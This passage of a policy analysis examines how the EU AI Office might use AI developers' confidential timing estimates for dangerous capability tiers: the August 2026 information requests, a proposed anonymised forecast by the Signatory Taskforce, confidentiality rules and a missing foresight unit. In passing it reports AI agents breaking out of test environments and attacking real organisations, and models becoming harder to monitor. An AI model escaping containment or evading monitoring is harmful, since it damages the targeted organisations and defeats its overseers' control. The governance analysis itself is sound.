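If the information is still insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists recalls among the measures available from August 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, both limits come to €15 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

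A fine for a bad estimate alone seems very unlikely. The Code is voluntary and the Act does not mention timing estimates, so the Office would have to argue that the bad estimate showed a failure to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The Office is more likely to use an estimate as evidence in a case about something else. If Northgate had put the chance of Tier 3 at 70% and built no safeguards, the Office could cite Northgate's own framework to show that the company had foreseen the problem.

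The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The estimates are part of the Code, so they are among the things it plans to check. Meta has not signed, so an official who wanted an estimate from Meta would first have to argue that Meta needs one to assess its risks properly.

| Possible use | What would allow it | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
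|---|---|---|
| Plan the Office's own evaluations | Access to unredacted frameworks, and Article 92 | None known |
| Ask why safeguards for the next tier are not ready | The Code's rule on risks that will soon be unacceptable | None known |
| Request the reasoning behind an estimate | Article 91 | Requests sent in August, with timing not among the reported subjects |
| Combine companies' forecasts | Cooperation through the Signatory Taskforce | Discussed in March |
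| Order a recall or impose a fine | Powers in force since 2 August | None known in connection with an estimate |

### The information requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is less plausible because it was a Saturday. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* broke the news that week, with confirmation from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

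One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

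Timing is not among the reported subjects, but the full questions are not public, so one of them could have touched on it. The part on monitoring is the most likely place, because signatories to the Code are supposed to use what they learn from monitoring their released models when they estimate timelines. A company that described its monitoring thoroughly might have mentioned this without being asked.

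It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the Act's rules for AI systems do not require a provider to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. But Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as requirements, so these companies probably could not ignore the requests.

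The requests came between OpenAI's 7 August warning about Astra and its 1 September declaration that the model had reached Critical, which was an ideal time to test an estimate. The public summary of OpenAI's framework for Europe was dated 28 May, so the full version should have contained an estimate for the next cyber tier, which roughly corresponds to Critical. An official could have compared what OpenAI expected in May with what it found ten weeks later. If the estimate had been 2028, the official could have asked which assumption was wrong and whether OpenAI had made the same assumption for the other risks. It is not known whether anyone at the Office did this.

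According to press reports summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. With that last question, the Commission asked about a trend, but still not about when a model will reach a higher tier.

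The Office understandably began by asking about incidents. Agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real organisations that summer, and the Office would have looked negligent if it had asked about forecasts for 2028 instead. But forecasts get neglected this way, because there is always something more urgent to ask about.

### Can the Office test models in time?

Knowing when a model will arrive helps the Office plan an evaluation only if it can get access to the model, which was not assured in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. Only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. A Commission spokesperson did not explain how officials would keep such a model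 secure once they had it.

Since August, the Office has had the power to evaluate models without waiting for a developer's offer, which makes timing estimates more useful to it. The Office could request access several months before it expects a model to reach a higher tier, and have a secure place to run the model by then. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

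In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the Office can keep up. They argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide, and that the Act's intermittent checks do not give regulators the right tools. They are writing about agents that act on their own, but their criticism of intermittent checks also applies to timing estimates, since a framework may be almost a year old when an official reads it.

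### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce on 30 January 2026. The AI Office chairs it, and the European Commission says it is meant to help companies apply the Code coherently.

The Taskforce discussed forecasting at its third meeting, on 27 March. Under the proposal, each provider would answer risk questions twice a year, and the answers would be combined into an anonymised forecast. Signatories brought up how often the exercise would take place and what it would mean for compliance, and the Office promised to come back with a concrete approach. CADE adds that research organisations presented forecasting and risk evaluation methods, and that the combined forecasts could inform companies' risk assessments.

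The concrete approach does not seem to have appeared. The Taskforce met again on 17 July, and *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office published its account of that meeting on 3 August. Neither CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* nor Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* mentions forecasts.

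Two items from July do relate to timing. The Office explained that companies can analyse how people use a model as part of monitoring it after release. Such analysis could improve a timing estimate if, for example, Northgate found that a few customers were already getting its Tier 2 model to break into well-defended systems.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to proceed if competitors start releasing unsafe models. The Office said that companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with safeguards on evidence and procedure. A company that wants to use such a clause has to know what its competitors are doing, and a combined forecast would be an obvious source. If the forecast showed that a rival was likely to reach a dangerous tier within months, the company might speed up its own work. The Office would therefore need to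 decide whether forecasts can count as evidence under these clauses before it circulates one. Forecasts describe what may happen, so they should not count as evidence that a competitor has already released an unsafe model.

The European Commission has published detailed work on other parts of the Code. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should be allowed to test models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a checklist. Nothing similar seems to exist for timing estimates.

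The October report interprets the Code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and by the principle of *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect. Northgate's four-sentence minimal answer fits the ordinary meaning but would be hard to defend under *effet utile*, because an estimate that could never change anybody's plans has no practical effect. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code's safety chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the Office issued a two-page note asking for probabilities at fixed deadlines, the note would therefore carry some weight, and nobody would need to reopen the Code.

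### Common questions and how often to ask them

Each company defines its own tiers, so the Office cannot average the dates in the companies' frameworks. Common questions would solve this if they described the same event for every company, such as a model becoming able to take over a fully updated operating system without human help by the end of 2027.

Good events are hard to choose. A question based on a public benchmark would be easy to answer, but passing the benchmark might have little to do with danger. If the question were based on one company's tier, it would suit that company but make all the others run new tests. The Office could probably settle for two or three events per risk and ask each company which of its own tiers is closest to each event.

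A forecast based on the Taskforce's answers would leave out Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, because the Taskforce consists of signatories. It could therefore understate the chance that any developer will soon have a dangerous model. Including small signatories could also make the forecast too low. If all 22 companies that have signed the safety chapter answered, and most of them honestly put their chance at 0%, the median would be 0% even if the leading companies were close to having such a model.

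A survey twice a year would be more frequent than the yearly framework review that the Code requires, but it might still miss a lot. OpenAI's first warnings about its last three tiers came 142, 78 and 25 days before it declared them. If survey rounds are six months apart and randomly timed, the chances of one falling within those intervals are about 78%, 43% and 14%. A survey could do better than these figures suggest, because companies may see a tier coming before they warn the public. The simplest remedy is to require a new answer whenever a company's probability changes by more than, say, 20 percentage points, and to keep the regular rounds for everyone else.

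The burden on a large developer would be small. It would report 24 probabilities per round, covering two events for each of four risks at three deadlines. A company that already makes careful estimates could fill these in within a day or two. If a company would need months, it probably has not been making such estimates.

The concern about compliance is harder to address. If answering the survey satisfied the Code's forecasting requirement, Northgate could cite the industry figure instead of making its own estimate, although the Code requires an estimate of when Northgate itself will have the model. If the survey didn't count toward the requirement, companies would have to do similar work twice and would put less effort into one of the two. The Office could let a company use its own survey answers, with its reasons added, as the estimate in its framework. The Office could then compare companies'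 estimates, but the answers would no longer be anonymous to it.

### What anonymity would gain and lose

Nobody appears to have argued publicly for or against the anonymous design in particular. The case for it is that Northgate's staff have less reason to understate their estimates if their names are not attached. Someone who puts their name to "70% within a year" on a form addressed to a regulator can expect a request for information, a call from the legal department, or both, and may write 30% instead. National statistics offices collect sensitive figures from companies on a similar basis, and promise that officials will not use them for enforcement.

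But anonymity would hide which company is close to a higher tier, which is what a regulator would most want to know. Suppose five companies answer, one of them estimates a 70% chance of reaching the next tier, and all five frameworks list that tier as "between 2027 and 2031". The Office would know that one of the five is probably about to build a dangerous model, but not which one. It could send information requests to all five to find out, but companies would then no longer trust the promise of anonymity.

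If the frameworks contained good estimates, the survey's anonymity would do little harm, because the Office could look up each company's estimate by name. The survey would then be useful mainly because it asks every company the same question and produces a figure the Office can share. The survey is most valuable when the named estimates are poor, but that is also when its anonymity does the most harm.

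Anonymity is also weak with few participants, and the chairs of the safety chapter assumed that its rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Suppose the Office tells five companies that their average answer is 29%. The company that said 70% can subtract its own answer and work out that the other four average about 19%, so it probably has a comfortable lead. The company that said 5% can work out that the others average 35%, and may decide to speed up.

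A combined forecast could also help safety. Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model depends on evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and the forecast might provide some of that evidence.

An anonymous survey would also prevent the Office from scoring individual companies. Permanent code names would let it track each company's forecasting record, but they could give away who the companies are. If Company C puts the chance of reaching a new tier at 80% and OpenAI declares that tier three months later, people will probably guess that Company C is OpenAI.

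A better design might separate the people who see the names from those who enforce the law. A small team, or an outside body bound by confidentiality, could hold the named answers, check them for obvious errors and pass on only the combined figures. Under a narrow emergency rule, it could also tell the enforcement staff to contact any company whose stated chance passes a certain level. Companies would know the rule in advance, and some would keep their answers just below the level, but the gap between their survey answers and their later declarations would eventually reveal this.

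### Confidentiality and the public

The Office must handle everything signatories send it under the Code's safety chapter in line with Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. This protection is a large part of why a company might put a useful date in its framework, since competitors would want to know it, and so might an intelligence service planning a theft.

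Because the estimates are not public, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. A researcher who suspects that a company has forecast "three years away" every year since 2025 cannot prove it. Software vendors do not see the estimates either. The public also cannot tell whether the Office reads them, which weakens the pressure on the Office to do so.

The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell raised a related concern in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November. They argued that the strictest obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these, including claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up the August requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. As far as the summary shows, they did not ask for checks on timing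 estimates. But verified figures on computing power would allow such checks, because the date and size of the next training run are usually the main assumptions behind an estimate.

Article 78 does not obviously prevent the Office from publishing a combined figure that nobody could trace to a company. A yearly statement such as "signatories put the chance that at least one of them will reach this level within 12 months at 60%" would help outsiders plan, and they could check it a year later. The Office could delay publication by some months and leave out the average, since that is the figure from which companies could most easily work out each other's answers. With so few respondents, it would still have to be careful, because when one company's forecast dominates the combined figure, publishing it comes close to revealing that company's forecast.

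### The missing foresight unit

The estimates are useful only if someone at the Office reads them. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. They thought constant urgent deadlines kept the existing staff from foresight work. In the same statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they backed a proposal to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with head-hunters, much higher pay for technical staff and faster hiring.

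Unlike any single company, a foresight unit could compare Northgate's estimate with those of its competitors and with public trends, and notice that Northgate expects to reach Tier 3 two years later than every company with similar test scores. It could keep every version of each estimate and score it once the outcome is known. It could also help decide which events the common questions should cover, because its staff would follow the tests closely enough to know when models are about to reach the maximum score on one.

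The Commission does not seem to have announced such a unit. The closest public equivalent is a "stocktaking" of technological developments that the Office presented in November 2026. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the stocktaking covered the latest AI capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also received a technological stocktaking at a meeting two days later.

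The AI Office is therefore following frontier AI. But a stocktaking describes the current state of the technology, and in its public account the Commission does not mention forecasts or say whether the Office drew on companies' estimates. Two of the stocktaking's subjects are close to what a forecaster would need. If the Office tracks the automation of AI research, for example, it would have good grounds to ask a company whether its estimate allows for faster progress.
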